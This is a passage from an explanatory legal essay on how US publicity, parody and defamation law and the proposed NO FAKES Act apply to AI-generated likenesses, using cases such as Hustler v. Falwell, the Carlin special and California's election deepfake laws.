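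These rulings are hard to reconcile with the football cases. Electronic Arts lost largely because it depicted its players accurately, while FX won even though it had aimed for accuracy. Dramas about real events need the freedom to be accurate, because a rule that rewards distortion would push writers to falsify the people they portray. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2011 that games have the same First Amendment protection as books and films, so the medium alone cannot justify the difference. The law professor Tushnet (2013) reported in *Keller v. EA* that a colleague thought the Ninth Circuit was discriminating between media.

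According to Tushnet (2016), the judges in Sarver's case set the game cases aside because Sarver, unlike a celebrity, had not invested time and money in building a performance he could sell. Rothman (2016), in *Ninth Circuit Tosses Hurt Locker Case*, agreed with the result but found this distinction unconvincing. The *Feud* case supports her criticism, since de Havilland had invested heavily in her public persona and also lost.

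A more useful test is whether the work replaces something the person does for a living. Hart's avatar played quarterback and No Doubt's avatars gave concerts, so users were paying for a simulated version of what the performers did themselves. Viewers of *Feud* watched Zeta-Jones act in a story about de Havilland, which did not replace a performance by de Havilland. Ambro would object that the football game did not reduce ticket sales or Hart's market value, and he may have been right about tickets. But he also acknowledged that professional players were paid for the same kind of use, so the harm to Hart was the lost licence fee.

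### A footballer in a fantasy film

Suppose a user asks a video model for a short fantasy film in which a famous current footballer appears as a king who fights a dragon. The footballer's face, body and voice look and sound real. He never agreed to take part, and the user sells the film online. The table compares how the film might fare under each approach.

| Approach | Passed | Failed or left open | The footballer's film |
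|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative use: is the likeness raw material or the main thing on offer? | The half-worm villains, Ulala | The Three Stooges portrait, No Doubt's and the college players' avatars | Probably passes if it has a story of its own |
| Predominant use: does the product mainly exploit the person's identity or comment on the person? | Works that mainly comment on the person | The gangster Twistelli | Probably fails |
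| Artistic relevance: is the name or likeness wholly unrelated to the work, or the work a disguised advertisement? | *Ginger and Fred* | The song "Rosa Parks" | Passes or fails depending on what counts as related |
| Strong protection for films: does the state have a compelling reason to interfere? | *The Hurt Locker* | Films that take the value of a marketable performance or persona | Uncertain, because he is a celebrity |

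The user has a stronger case under the transformative test because the king does not play football. Even the majority in Hart's case thought that a violent shooting game featuring the Pope and the Dalai Lama might pass because of the contrast between the men and the violence. A film that adds little of its own is at more risk. When Hallmark put Paris Hilton's head on a cartoon waitress for a birthday card, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the card as transformative without a trial, partly because Hilton had played at being a waitress in her reality show. Similarly, if the king defeats the dragon by throwing a football, the film is closer to the games that lost in court.

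The Missouri test gives the opposite result. The film makes no comment on the footballer, and an invented king would serve the story just as well, so the footballer is there mainly to attract buyers.

The relevance test from *Ginger and Fred* can be applied in two ways here. The footballer appears in the film, so on one reading his likeness is related to it. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, allows a claim when someone uses a likeness solely to attract attention to a work unrelated to the person, and this film is not about him. The transformative and relevance tests can therefore conflict. Taking the footballer out of football makes the film more transformative but less related to him, while putting him in a realistic match would make it more clearly related and much less transformative.

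The film rulings do not settle the matter either. The user has made a film, but the footballer has the kind of marketable persona that the judges in Sarver's case treated as an exception. De Havilland also had a marketable persona, but *Feud* was about events in her life. If the footballer could sue in either California or Missouri, the result might depend on which state he chose.

Replacing the footballer with a film actor makes the user's position worse. Film actors play parts like a king in a fantasy film, so a court that followed the No Doubt case could find that the digital figure does what the actor is famous for doing. The dragon would then count for no more than the outer-space setting did in *Band Hero*. A model that treated "famous person in a fantasy scene" as one category would not distinguish the actor from the footballer.

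### What changes when a model makes the work

All these rulings concern works that people made. The lawsuits against Lovo and Suno have not led to a ruling that applies the tests to AI-generated work, so anyone who applies them to a generated clip is relying mostly on analogy.

Mosk's test requires that a work become "primarily the defendant's own expression", but it is unclear whose expression a generated clip is. A user who types "the footballer as a king fighting a dragon" supplies a one-line idea, and the model supplies the castle, the lighting and the camera movements. If the footballer sues the user, the user may have little expression of their own to show. The model maker, if sued instead, did not choose the king or the dragon. A user who writes a script, rejects forty versions and edits the rest has a much stronger case than one who accepts the first result.

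A court could avoid the problem by looking only at the finished clip, as the California justices did with the Jonah Hex comics. Kirby's case also supports this approach, since new expression was enough there without any message behind it. But Curren notes in *Digital Replicas* (2023) that the Copyright Review Board refused to register an AI-generated image because it had no human author, and a court might borrow that decision to find that the model's additions are nobody's "own" expression. The Board's decision concerned who may own a picture, though, and people may be free to publish pictures that nobody owns.

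Hart's case is the closest guide for model makers. The judges gave Electronic Arts no credit for what users might do with its editing tools, and they put some weight on Hart's likeness being the default. By the same reasoning, a model maker would have to defend a plain, realistic clip of the footballer playing football as the model produced it, even if users could also ask for fantasy scenes.

A photorealistic work is harder to defend, but it can still be transformative. The likeness in the Woods collage was literal, and the judges in No Doubt's case accepted in principle that context can transform an exact copy. DC Comics and Sega took the easier route of changing the person. Photorealism rules that out, so the user must rely entirely on the context in which the person appears. If a model drew the footballer as a caricature or a cartoon, the user could rely on both the changed likeness and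 the context.

Generative AI also makes elaborate settings easy to produce. Sega's designers put a great deal of work into building a 25th-century world, so that world was decent evidence that the company was selling more than a singer's looks. A model can put a castle behind any celebrity in response to one word. If scenery were enough, a seller of fake celebrity videos could avoid every publicity claim by adding some, much as Greenaway feared game companies would do by adding an editing menu. A sensible reading of the test would ask whether the setting gives the person a different role or meaning, regardless of how detailed it is or how much work it took.

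Curren argues that the transformative test, applied to digital replicas, favours actors, which fits the reasoning in No Doubt's case. Mundy-Jackson, in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism* (2026), draws on an older division of the value of fame into information about celebrities, which anyone may generally use, and merchandise and advertising, which the celebrity controls. He observes that a star's performance in a film does not fit neatly into any of these categories. His article is mainly about contracts and largely leaves the First Amendment aside, but generated films raise a similar problem. The film rulings protect stories about real people, and the merchandise rulings stop others from selling pictures of them. A generated film that stars the footballer without being about him does not fit neatly under either set of rulings.

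## Judging parody and satire

The word "parody" appears in digital replica laws and in company rules, and it covers two defences. The first depends on the target, since someone who mocks a song, a brand or a person may borrow more from it than someone who uses it to mock something else. The second depends on belief, since a statement that no reasonable person would take as fact cannot defame anyone. A work can qualify for only one of them. A faked recording that mocks a mayor may still fool voters. A picture of her as a famous comic-book villain fools nobody, but whoever owns the rights to the villain may object because the picture mocks the mayor, not the villain.

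### What the joke is aimed at

The leading case on what a parody targets is *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a commercial parody can be fair use. The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked for permission to make a comic version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and released it even though the music publisher, Acuff-Rose, refused. The group kept the opening line and the bass riff but replaced Orbison's romantic lyrics with crude ones. Justice David Souter explained that a parody has to imitate a work in order to comment on it, while satire comments on something else, so it "can stand on its own two feet" and needs a reason for borrowing. Without one, he suspected, the artist might only want "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh". He accepted that satire that borrows could still be fair use, especially when people are unlikely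 to buy it instead of the original.

The Supreme Court narrowed fair use in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 *Vanity Fair* had paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that Warhol could base one illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol made fifteen more works from it. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's owner paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to use one of them and paid Goldsmith nothing. The Court ruled 7–2 for Goldsmith. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that both pictures illustrated magazine stories about Prince, so the foundation needed a particular reason for using her photograph, and a new style or meaning was not enough. She contrasted Warhol's soup cans, which used Campbell's label to comment on consumer goods. The California Supreme Court had suggested that Warhol's portraits might be protected against a celebrity's publicity claim,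 so a picture could survive a claim by the person it shows and still infringe the photographer's copyright.

A parody of a brand can also lose in court because it harms the brand's reputation. VIP Products sold a dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, labeled "Bad Spaniels" and "Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet". In 2023 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the test from the *Ginger and Fred* case does not protect a seller who uses the joke as its own brand. Justice Elena Kagan added that a successful parody still makes confusion less likely, since brand owners seldom ridicule themselves. In January 2025 the trial judge found that buyers were unlikely to be confused, but still ruled against VIP because linking the whiskey with dog excrement damaged the brand's reputation.

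The most useful case for publicity claims is *Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1996). Cardtoons designed trading cards that caricatured active baseball players, such as "Treasury Bonds" for Barry Bonds, and joked about their pay and egos. When the players' union threatened to sue, Cardtoons asked a court to declare the cards lawful. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the cards violated Oklahoma's publicity statute, which had no exception for parody. It held that the First Amendment protected them anyway, even though Cardtoons meant to sell them. The judges reasoned that celebrities rarely license ridicule of themselves, so a right to refuse would mostly suppress criticism.

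Parody is a weaker defense in advertising. Samsung claimed that its advertisement with a robot evoking Vanna White was a parody, but the Ninth Circuit rejected this defense because the advertisement's main message was to buy Samsung's video recorders. A soap maker who adds a joke about Cranston to an advertisement should expect the same result.

These rulings help with the third of the five requests, the campaign video in which the mayor is a villain. The video mocks the mayor, so she is in the same position as the baseball players, and California's publicity statute exempts political campaigns in any case. If the villain is the Joker, the video uses DC Comics' character to mock somebody else, which is satire in Souter's sense. The campaign might reply that the Joker evokes a story about a city that has fallen to criminals. That gives it some reason to use him, but an invented villain in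 face paint could make nearly the same point. If the model offers an invented villain instead, the video can still mock the mayor, and most of DC's complaint goes away.

### Whether anyone could take it as fact

In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock advertisement for the liqueur Campari. In the real ads, celebrities talked about their "first time" drinking it. In *Hustler*'s version, the television preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The page carried a small-print warning not to take it seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the page as describing real events, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

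The Supreme Court reversed the award without dissent in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Chief Justice William Rehnquist held that a public figure cannot collect damages for the distress that such a publication causes unless it contains a false statement of fact and was published with the degree of fault required for defamation. He thought "outrageousness" too subjective a standard because jurors would apply their own tastes, and he pointed to a long history of cruel political cartoons. Under this ruling, liability for a joke about a public figure therefore depends on whether it makes a false statement that people could believe, not on how cruel or sexual it is.

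*Hustler*'s readers saw a printed page in a magazine known for crude humour. A generated video could put the same words in Falwell's voice, and a stranger could post it without the magazine's context. The legal standard would be the same, but a jury might well reach a different conclusion about whether people could reasonably take the content as fact.

### Two portrayals of Karen Bass

In 2026, Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, ran for mayor of Los Angeles against Karen Bass with a campaign known for AI-generated videos, including one that showed Bass as the Joker. He lost, and Scher (2026) argued in *The Defeat of Spencer Pratt Is a Defeat of AI Slop* that the videos had attracted views but driven away voters, though his defeat alone doesn't show what effect they had.

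The other example is a 23-second audio clip that an account devoted to local crime posted on X on 3 December 2026. In it, a voice like Bass's says that Los Angeles "can afford to lose a few gardeners and cooks", because more illegal immigrants will soon replace them. Bass called the clip fake and AI-generated, according to MyNewsLA's *Bass Blasts ‘AI-Generated’ Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026). John Alle, the founder of a campaign group in Santa Monica, shared the clip and said that several AI sources had verified it.

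The Joker video and the clip both portray Bass as contemptuous of her city, and both could hurt her with voters. Nobody could mistake the Joker video for real footage, but the clip begins in mid-sentence, as a secret recording might, and contains nothing funny. If Bass is right that the clip is fake, a court could treat it as a false statement about what she said, and she could sue whoever knowingly faked it. Her denial does not prove that it is fake, since politicians can also disown genuine recordings. A platform would need other evidence, such as the full recording or the name of whoever made the clip.

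It is easier to see what separates the two by starting from the Joker video and changing one feature at a time.

If the parody drops the exaggeration and shows Bass calmly announcing from her desk that she will close three fire stations, viewers could believe it. But exaggeration keeps a joke from being believed only if the audience knows what would be normal. A line that sounds absurd to a politician's supporters may sound like a revealing slip to her opponents.

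The fictional role does more to signal parody, because the costume is visible in every frame. But it doesn't make everything in the story read as fiction. If Bass, as the Joker, takes a bag of money from a named developer, viewers will know the face paint is fictional but may still conclude that Bass took a bribe.

Realism matters mainly when the scene could plausibly have happened. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) described an advertisement in which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks his successor. Lifelike faces would not make anyone believe the machine was real. But a lifelike picture of Newsom shaking hands with a criminal could mislead people, even though it would use the same technique and take less effort.

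An audio clip has no costume or set, so only the words and the delivery can show that it is a joke. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), Matthew Groh and colleagues asked 2,215 people to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones, and found that they relied more on how something was said than on what was said. If that holds for jokes, an absurd script read in a convincing voice will fool more people than its writer expects.

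Reposting a parody can remove whatever showed its first audience that it was a joke. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president, in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk then shared it on X without the label, and far more people saw his post than would normally see one of Kohls's. Reposting can separate a video from its caption but not from a costume worn in it, so a tester should judge the file alone, and then its most misleading ten seconds.

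### An hour of George Carlin

The comedian George Carlin died in 2008. In January 2024 the podcast *Dudesy*, hosted by Will Sasso and Chad Kultgen, released an hour-long special called *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*. A voice like Carlin's joked about mass shootings, reality television and AI. The narrator, supposedly an AI called Dudesy, told listeners at the start that they were not hearing Carlin and compared itself to a human impressionist.

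Carlin's estate sued that month in federal court in Los Angeles, alleging infringement of his copyrights and his right of publicity. A spokeswoman for Sasso then told the *New York Times* that Dudesy was a fictional character and that Kultgen had written the whole special. If so, this weakened the estate's claim that an AI had been trained on Carlin's routines, but not its complaint about the voice, since the special imitated Carlin's voice whoever wrote the script. The parties settled in April 2024, before any judge ruled on the claims. The podcasters agreed to take the special down permanently and not to use Carlin's image, voice or likeness again without the estate's approval.

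The special was unlikely to mislead many listeners, because it announced that the performer was not Carlin and most people who know his work know that he is dead. It was weaker as parody, because its jokes mocked American life, as Carlin's own did, rather than Carlin himself. The podcasters were offering a new Carlin show, which is close to what the court objected to when *Band Hero* let players run a No Doubt concert. The comparison with human impressionists has some force, since they also work in other people's voices, but their audiences usually enjoy the difference between the performer and the person, which the special tried to eliminate.

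The fifth request, a chatbot that speaks as a living singer under the label "parody", has the same weakness. If it just chats about touring and thanks fans for their support, it is an imitation despite the label. A chatbot that turned every answer into a boast about her perfume range would at least be making fun of her. Because a chatbot writes new lines for each fan, its maker cannot check every joke in advance, and it may mix plausible but false claims about her with the jokes.

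### Election deepfake laws in court

Governor Newsom denounced the Harris video and signed two laws in September 2024. AB 2839 covered people who distributed deceptive election content, and AB 2655 covered large online platforms. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by Kohls's lawyers, reports that he sued within minutes. The satirical website the Babylon Bee and others later joined the litigation.

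AB 2839 applied to audio or video that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record, if it showed candidates doing or saying something they had not and was likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such content could sue over it. The law allowed satire if it carried a disclaimer. Judge John Mendez blocked the law provisionally in October 2024 and permanently on 29 August 2025.

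Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, citing the 2024 robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay home. But in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished only fakes that harmed a candidate, not those that helped one. He also found that it went beyond defamation, since harm only had to be likely and people other than the victim could sue, and that California had not shown that narrower measures would fail. He suggested limiting the law to false statements about when and how to vote, or letting only injured candidates sue.

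He also found the law too vague, since the same clip might please one voter and repel another. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris video broke the law, the lawyer took no position. That is damaging because the state would enforce the law. Anyone writing a rule for a model should be able to say whether their own leading example breaks it.

Mendez's treatment of satire is less convincing. California argued that AB 2839 did not cover real satire because real satire does not pass for an authentic record. Mendez replied that people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and that a realistic voice was enough to make a video "falsely appear" authentic. But the law's definition referred to a reasonable person, and when the *Hustler* jury was asked a similar question, it looked at the whole page, not only its most realistic part. A judge who read AB 2839 that way could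 have exempted much obvious satire, though this reading was harder to adopt because the state said nothing about the Harris video.

AB 2655 required platforms to remove or label deceptive election content that users reported. Mendez struck it down in August 2025 on a different ground, that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. California appealed in September and asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate the law. In March the plaintiffs argued in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) that the law also violated the First Amendment. Their questions to the court concern only AB 2655.

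Other states' laws have had mixed results. On 30 January 2026, in another case brought by the Babylon Bee, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a Hawaii law that threatened violators with prison. The Washington Times (2026) reported that she, like Mendez, thought the state had less restrictive options. Minnesota's 2023 ban is still in force. A federal appeals court declined to suspend it in February because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling did not address free speech.

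A dispute in Montana shows how hard it can be to classify a picture. The state's 2025 law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated material that depicts a candidate with intent to injure their reputation or deceive voters, during the 60 days before voting begins. Accountability in State Government, a political committee whose treasurer is the former legislator Dan Bartel, mailed out altered pictures of state legislators. Some showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun badges, and another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. The images represented legislation the legislators had supported, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent Bartel.

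Three candidates complained, and the state's election regulator, Chris Gallus, opened an investigation. In August, the day before a court hearing, he said he would dismiss the complaints because the mailers were satire and needed no disclaimer. He was surely right about the petrol pump. The flags are a closer question, because a legislator could easily have held one at a rally, and a voter who glanced at the mailer might have taken it for a real photograph. Both mailers had the same kind of target and the same purpose, and they differed only in whether someone could believe the picture was real.

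Judge Susan Watters granted Bartel and his committee a preliminary injunction on 16 September 2026. She found that Gallus's change of mind had not ended the dispute, that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint, and that it was broader than necessary to protect elections. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* lists no appeal. Watters's order protects only the plaintiffs, as does Mendez's on AB 2839. Anyone else who posts a similar image in either state would have to win their own case, though they could cite these rulings.

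### Labels on jokes

Mendez rejected AB 2839's compromise of requiring a label on realistic parody and satire instead of banning them, writing that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke", a sentence Park later repeated. On narrower grounds, he objected that the required text would have filled the whole screen in many videos and that the government would have been dictating words to a comedian. When California offered to drop the rule on text size, Mendez answered that the state would then be singling out humour for labels while fakes made to deceive people went without.

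In a 2022 brief to the Supreme Court, the satirical newspaper *The Onion* argued that parody works by briefly fooling readers before they see the joke, and that a warning at the top spoils the effect. Justice Souter had made a related point in 2 Live Crew's case: "Parody serves its goals whether labeled or not".

Still, Hustler's page carried a disclaimer and Kohls labelled his own video, and neither parody seems to have lost its audience. A small notice, or one at the end of a clip, weakens a joke much less than a full screen of official text. The courts' objections also apply most strongly to governments, which the First Amendment restrains, and a company that labels its own model's output does not raise the same problem.

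Supporters of labels reply that confusion harms viewers. California told Mendez that a voter could have mistaken the Harris video for real, and its expert testified that people remember political deepfakes, which spread too fast for officials to correct. The plaintiffs' expert said that crowdsourced notes and Grok, the AI chatbot on X, already provide effective corrections at scale. If the Bass clip is fake, it shows the risk of relying on such corrections, because the AI sources that Alle consulted gave him the wrong answer and he passed it on.

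Experiments give some support to both camps. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed invented political scandals to 5,750 Americans. Close to half of the viewers believed the scandals, but people believed text and audio versions about as readily as video. This weakens the case for a special rule about video and suggests that a fake recording like the one Bass describes could do as much damage as fake footage.

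Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, tested labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it might be misleading. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that mentioned only AI did little to change whether people said they would engage with the post. This suggests that satirists can use a modest label to reduce false beliefs without driving their audience away.

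The wording of a label still matters, because "AI-generated" does not indicate whether a claim is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024, with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain, that this label made people rate headlines as less accurate even when they were true. A label such as "satire" shows confused viewers that the content is not meant as fact. In a 2019 study of ordinary social media posts, R. Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen found that a notice identifying the source as humorous reduced belief in false stories more than warnings from fact-checkers did.

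Labels work less well when fake content makes a serious accusation. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments with 175 to 275 participants each. Participants watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first read a warning that it was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but many who believed the warning still judged the person partly by the confession.

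These studies used misleading images, headlines and confessions, so they are only indirect evidence about AI-made comedy. Viewers who get a joke may discount its content more thoroughly than viewers who have only read a warning. Still, the studies suggest using a label to supplement a joke that people can already recognise. If a user asks a model for a fake secret recording of the mayor insulting immigrants and promises to mark it as parody, the sensible response is to offer a version that nobody could believe even without the label.

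## What digital replica laws permit and forbid

Courts developed the rules on publicity, fiction and parody case by case, nearly always for works made by people. More recently, legislators have begun writing statutes on digital replicas. The most detailed is the NO FAKES Act of 2026 (S. 4591), a US Senate bill that would give everyone a federal right over replicas of their voice and appearance. Congress has not passed it, but Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms support it, according to S&P Global (2026). Some state laws already have exceptions very similar to the bill's.

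The sponsors reintroduced the NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026. The law firm Manatt, in its briefing *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, counts this as the fourth version in roughly three years. In June the Judiciary Committee replaced the entire text with its own, and the U.S. Senate printed both versions in one document, with the discarded one first. Descriptions written before June may therefore mention wording that the committee has changed.

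### What counts as a replica

Under the bill, a digital replica is a new, computer-generated voice or image that is "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as a particular person. It qualifies only if the person never gave the performance, or if somebody altered a real performance so much that its "fundamental character" changed. The definition would cover an edited speech in which a mayor seems to confess to a crime, but not a remix or remaster that the copyright owner has authorised.

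The bill covers only highly realistic replicas, so it excludes cartoons, however easily people recognise their subjects. The Winter brothers could not have used the bill against the half-worm villains, nor could Vanna White have used it against Samsung's robot. The bill does not define how realistic a replica must be to qualify. The digital Ryan Hart of 2006 might not have qualified, while a player in a current football game probably would.

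The other requirement, that the person be readily identifiable, excludes faint resemblances, such as a Walter White with a stranger's face. The bill also covers only voices and visual likenesses, so it excludes a phrase such as "Here's Johnny" and a chatbot that writes in a singer's name but never speaks or shows her face. A cloned voice is enough on its own, so the bill would cover the chatbot if it used a clone of the singer's voice. It would also cover an animated Woody with a clone of Tom Hanks's voice.

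The bill would protect more people than California's judge-made right of publicity, and in more situations, but against fewer kinds of imitation. Bette Midler's claim against Ford depended on her being a professional singer with a widely known voice, and on the imitation being used to sell something. The bill would protect everyone, even against clips that earn nothing. It would not have covered Ford's commercial, though, because a person, Ula Hedwig, did the imitating.

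Liability begins when somebody makes a replica available to the public. A user may break this rule by posting a generated clip of Cranston, but not by generating the clip and keeping it on a laptop. The Copyright Office had recommended the same rule.

### Licences and protection after death

A living person could license the right but could not sell it outright, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. A licence would last at most ten years and would need a signature and "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". A child's licence would last at most five years, end when the child turned 18, and need a court's approval. These limits would not apply to licences under a union agreement that deals with replicas.

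The requirement to describe the uses matters because people now license replicas for open-ended commercial work. In 2026, the Australian footballer Cristian Volpato licensed his "synthetic twin" to Callandor, a Los Angeles company that records athletes' consent, licensing terms and biometric data so that brands can use their replicas (Blake, 2026, *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights*). Under the bill, an American contract allowing "any commercial use" would probably be invalid, while one that listed sportswear advertisements and fan messages would probably be valid. Replicas made under a valid licence could still be used on its terms after it expired, so a studio would not have to withdraw a finished film.

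Any company with an exclusive contract for a recording artist's services, such as a record label, could also sue over a replica of that artist. Universal had to rely on copyright to get "Heart on My Sleeve" taken down, but under the bill, a label in that position could object to the imitation of the voice itself.

After death the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they had made or authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness in the previous two years. The committee made this condition very easy to meet by counting the continued sale of a recording or film in which the person is readily identifiable. For a well-known actor or singer, the limit would therefore in practice be 70 years, if the heirs filed the renewal notices with the Copyright Office.

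The bill would also cover people who died before it became law. It would not cover Bela Lugosi, because 70 years had passed since his death by August 2026. Marilyn Monroe's heirs could hold the right until August 2032, and George Carlin's until June 2078. But the heirs of anyone who died ten or more years earlier would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect, and would apparently lose the right if they missed the deadline. A public register would at least let film-makers and model makers check whether somebody still controls a dead actor's replica, which is hard to find out now.

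### News, biography and satire

The bill lists several uses that need no permission. A replica may appear in genuine news, public affairs or sports coverage if it is the subject of the story or materially relevant to it. A news channel could therefore show the disputed clip of Karen Bass while reporting on whether it is real. The bill also exempts "fleeting or negligible" uses. None of the exceptions applies to sexually explicit material.

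Another exception covers documentary, historical and biographical works, "including some degree of fictionalization", in which the replica represents the person "as the individual". A drama like *Feud* could portray Olivia de Havilland with a digital replica and invent some of her conversations. The exception does not apply if the replica creates the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. It also generally does not cover a cloned voice in a song on a film's soundtrack, so the makers of a film about a singer could show a digital version of her in an interview but would usually need permission to have the clone sing.

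The words "as the individual" exclude anyone who appears in a fictional role. A film in which the footballer plays a king cannot use this exception, however original its story, because he is not representing himself. A sincere fan film that puts Cranston's face on Walter White has the same problem. A leading role is too large to count as negligible, though a brief appearance might. That leaves the exception for "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", which does not easily cover a straightforward fantasy or a tribute.

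The result is stricter than the California Supreme Court's test, under which giving the footballer a new role would have helped the user. It makes sense for actors, who sell performances in fictional roles and would be competing with their own replicas, but less sense for a politician or a footballer, who loses little work when somebody casts a lifelike copy as a king. The First Amendment would still apply, so a court could protect the fantasy film even though the bill does not exempt it, but the user would have to win that argument in a lawsuit.

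*Forrest Gump* (1994) is a harder example. The film-makers altered archive footage of President John F. Kennedy so that he appears to meet the film's invented hero and speak new lines. Kennedy appears as himself, which supports an exemption, but it is unclear whether a comic meeting with a fictional character is a "historical or biographical" portrayal with "some degree" of fiction. The film-makers could also call the scene satire. A studio planning the same scene today would probably consult its lawyers and might consult Kennedy's family.

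The satire exception covers both satire and parody, even when the joke does not target the person replicated, so it does not repeat the distinction that Justice Souter drew in 2 Live Crew's case. It protects the campaign video of the mayor as a villain. The Carlin special might also qualify because its jokes were social satire, although his estate would answer that a new hour of Carlin merely substitutes for his own shows. Much would depend on how judges read the exception's phrases "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest".

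An advertisement is exempt only if it promotes one of these permitted works and the replica is relevant to that work. A trailer for a biographical film qualifies, but the soap advertisement with Cranston's face does not. A joke in the script would not exempt it unless the advertisement was genuine parody.

### Tools that can copy anyone

The bill treats a company that offers a tool to the public differently from users who distribute replicas made with it. The company would not be liable for those replicas unless the tool is designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", has only limited commercial value for anything else, or is marketed for that purpose.

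A video model like Sora 2 is outside all three because people use it for many other things. An add-on file trained to make an image model reproduce one named actress without her permission is covered, and so is a service that advertises songs in Drake's voice without his consent. The voice company Lovo would be harder to place, because a court would have to decide whether "Kyle Snow" is a specifically identified individual.

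Under this rule, if a user asked a general model for the soap advertisement and broadcast the result, Cranston's claim under the bill would be against the soap maker. The model maker would have no duty to refuse the request, recognise the face or attach a label. It would have to be careful about its own marketing, and if it ran a public feed, as OpenAI did with Sora, it would have to deal with complaints about users' posts. The company could decide almost everything else about what the model makes.

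The sponsors had good reason to protect general tools, since otherwise every maker of video software would be liable for whatever its customers did. The case for that protection is weaker when the model adds a real person's face that the user didn't request. A user who types "Walter White" and gets Cranston has not asked for a replica of anyone, and may not know enough to be liable. The user and the toolmaker could then each blame the other, and Cranston would have to rely on getting the clip removed.

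Under the bill, model makers would face a new federal rule as well as the older state ones. The bill would replace state claims about replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs, but not claims under state law that already existed on 2 January 2025. The musicians suing Suno under older publicity laws could presumably have brought much the same case even with the bill in force. States could also keep passing laws about sexual or election-related replicas, and the bill would not affect their rules on ordinary advertising.

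### Removal, reply and payment

The bill regulates platforms mainly through complaints. If the mayor finds a realistic video of herself on a site where users upload material, she can send the site's registered agent a signed notice that identifies her and the video and gives her contact details. She must also state that she believes in good faith that the replica is unauthorised and that no exception applies.

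To stay protected from liability, the site must take the video down as soon as is technically and practically feasible. The bill sets no deadline in hours, unlike the 48-hour rule for intimate images. The site must also remove later uploads that match the video's digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file that identifies it. This catches reposts, but not a new clip of the mayor made with the same model. Apart from this matching, the site has no duty to search for replicas. The committee excluded anything players create or customise inside a video game from its definition of user uploads, so a game does not come under the rules for upload sites merely because its players build lookalikes.

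Whoever posted the video can reply with a counter-notice. It needs a notarized handwritten signature, a street address and telephone number, and a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The poster must also explain briefly why the video is lawful, for example because it is satire, and agree to the authority of a federal court. The site then sends the mayor a copy. It may restore the video after at least 14 days, but it does not have to. If the mayor sues in the meantime, the video stays down.

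These steps are much harder on the poster than on the person complaining. A notice can carry an electronic signature and needs no notary. The similar copyright removal procedure requires no notary from either side. To reply, an anonymous satirist would have to give the mayor in the video a name and address. Even a satirist who never replied could lose their anonymity, because a court clerk must order the site to identify them if the mayor files the right papers. If the mayor's opponents post their video ten days before the election and she complains at once, it will be offline on election day unless the site takes the legal risk of leaving it up.

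Anyone who knowingly misrepresents an important point in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. This penalty could deter a careless law firm, but it would be less effective against a politician who sincerely believes that a cruel video cannot be satire.

Damages for a violation depend on who committed it. An individual owes $5,000 for each work that contains an unauthorised replica, and a company that is not an online service owes $25,000. An online service that has made a good-faith effort to follow the removal rules also owes $25,000 per work. Without that effort, it owes $5,000 for every copy or display, up to $750,000 per work. The injured person can instead claim their actual losses plus the violator's profits if the total is higher. A court can add punitive damages for wilful violations. A plaintiff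 who wins also recovers legal fees, but a defendant who wins recovers them only if the claim was brought in bad faith.

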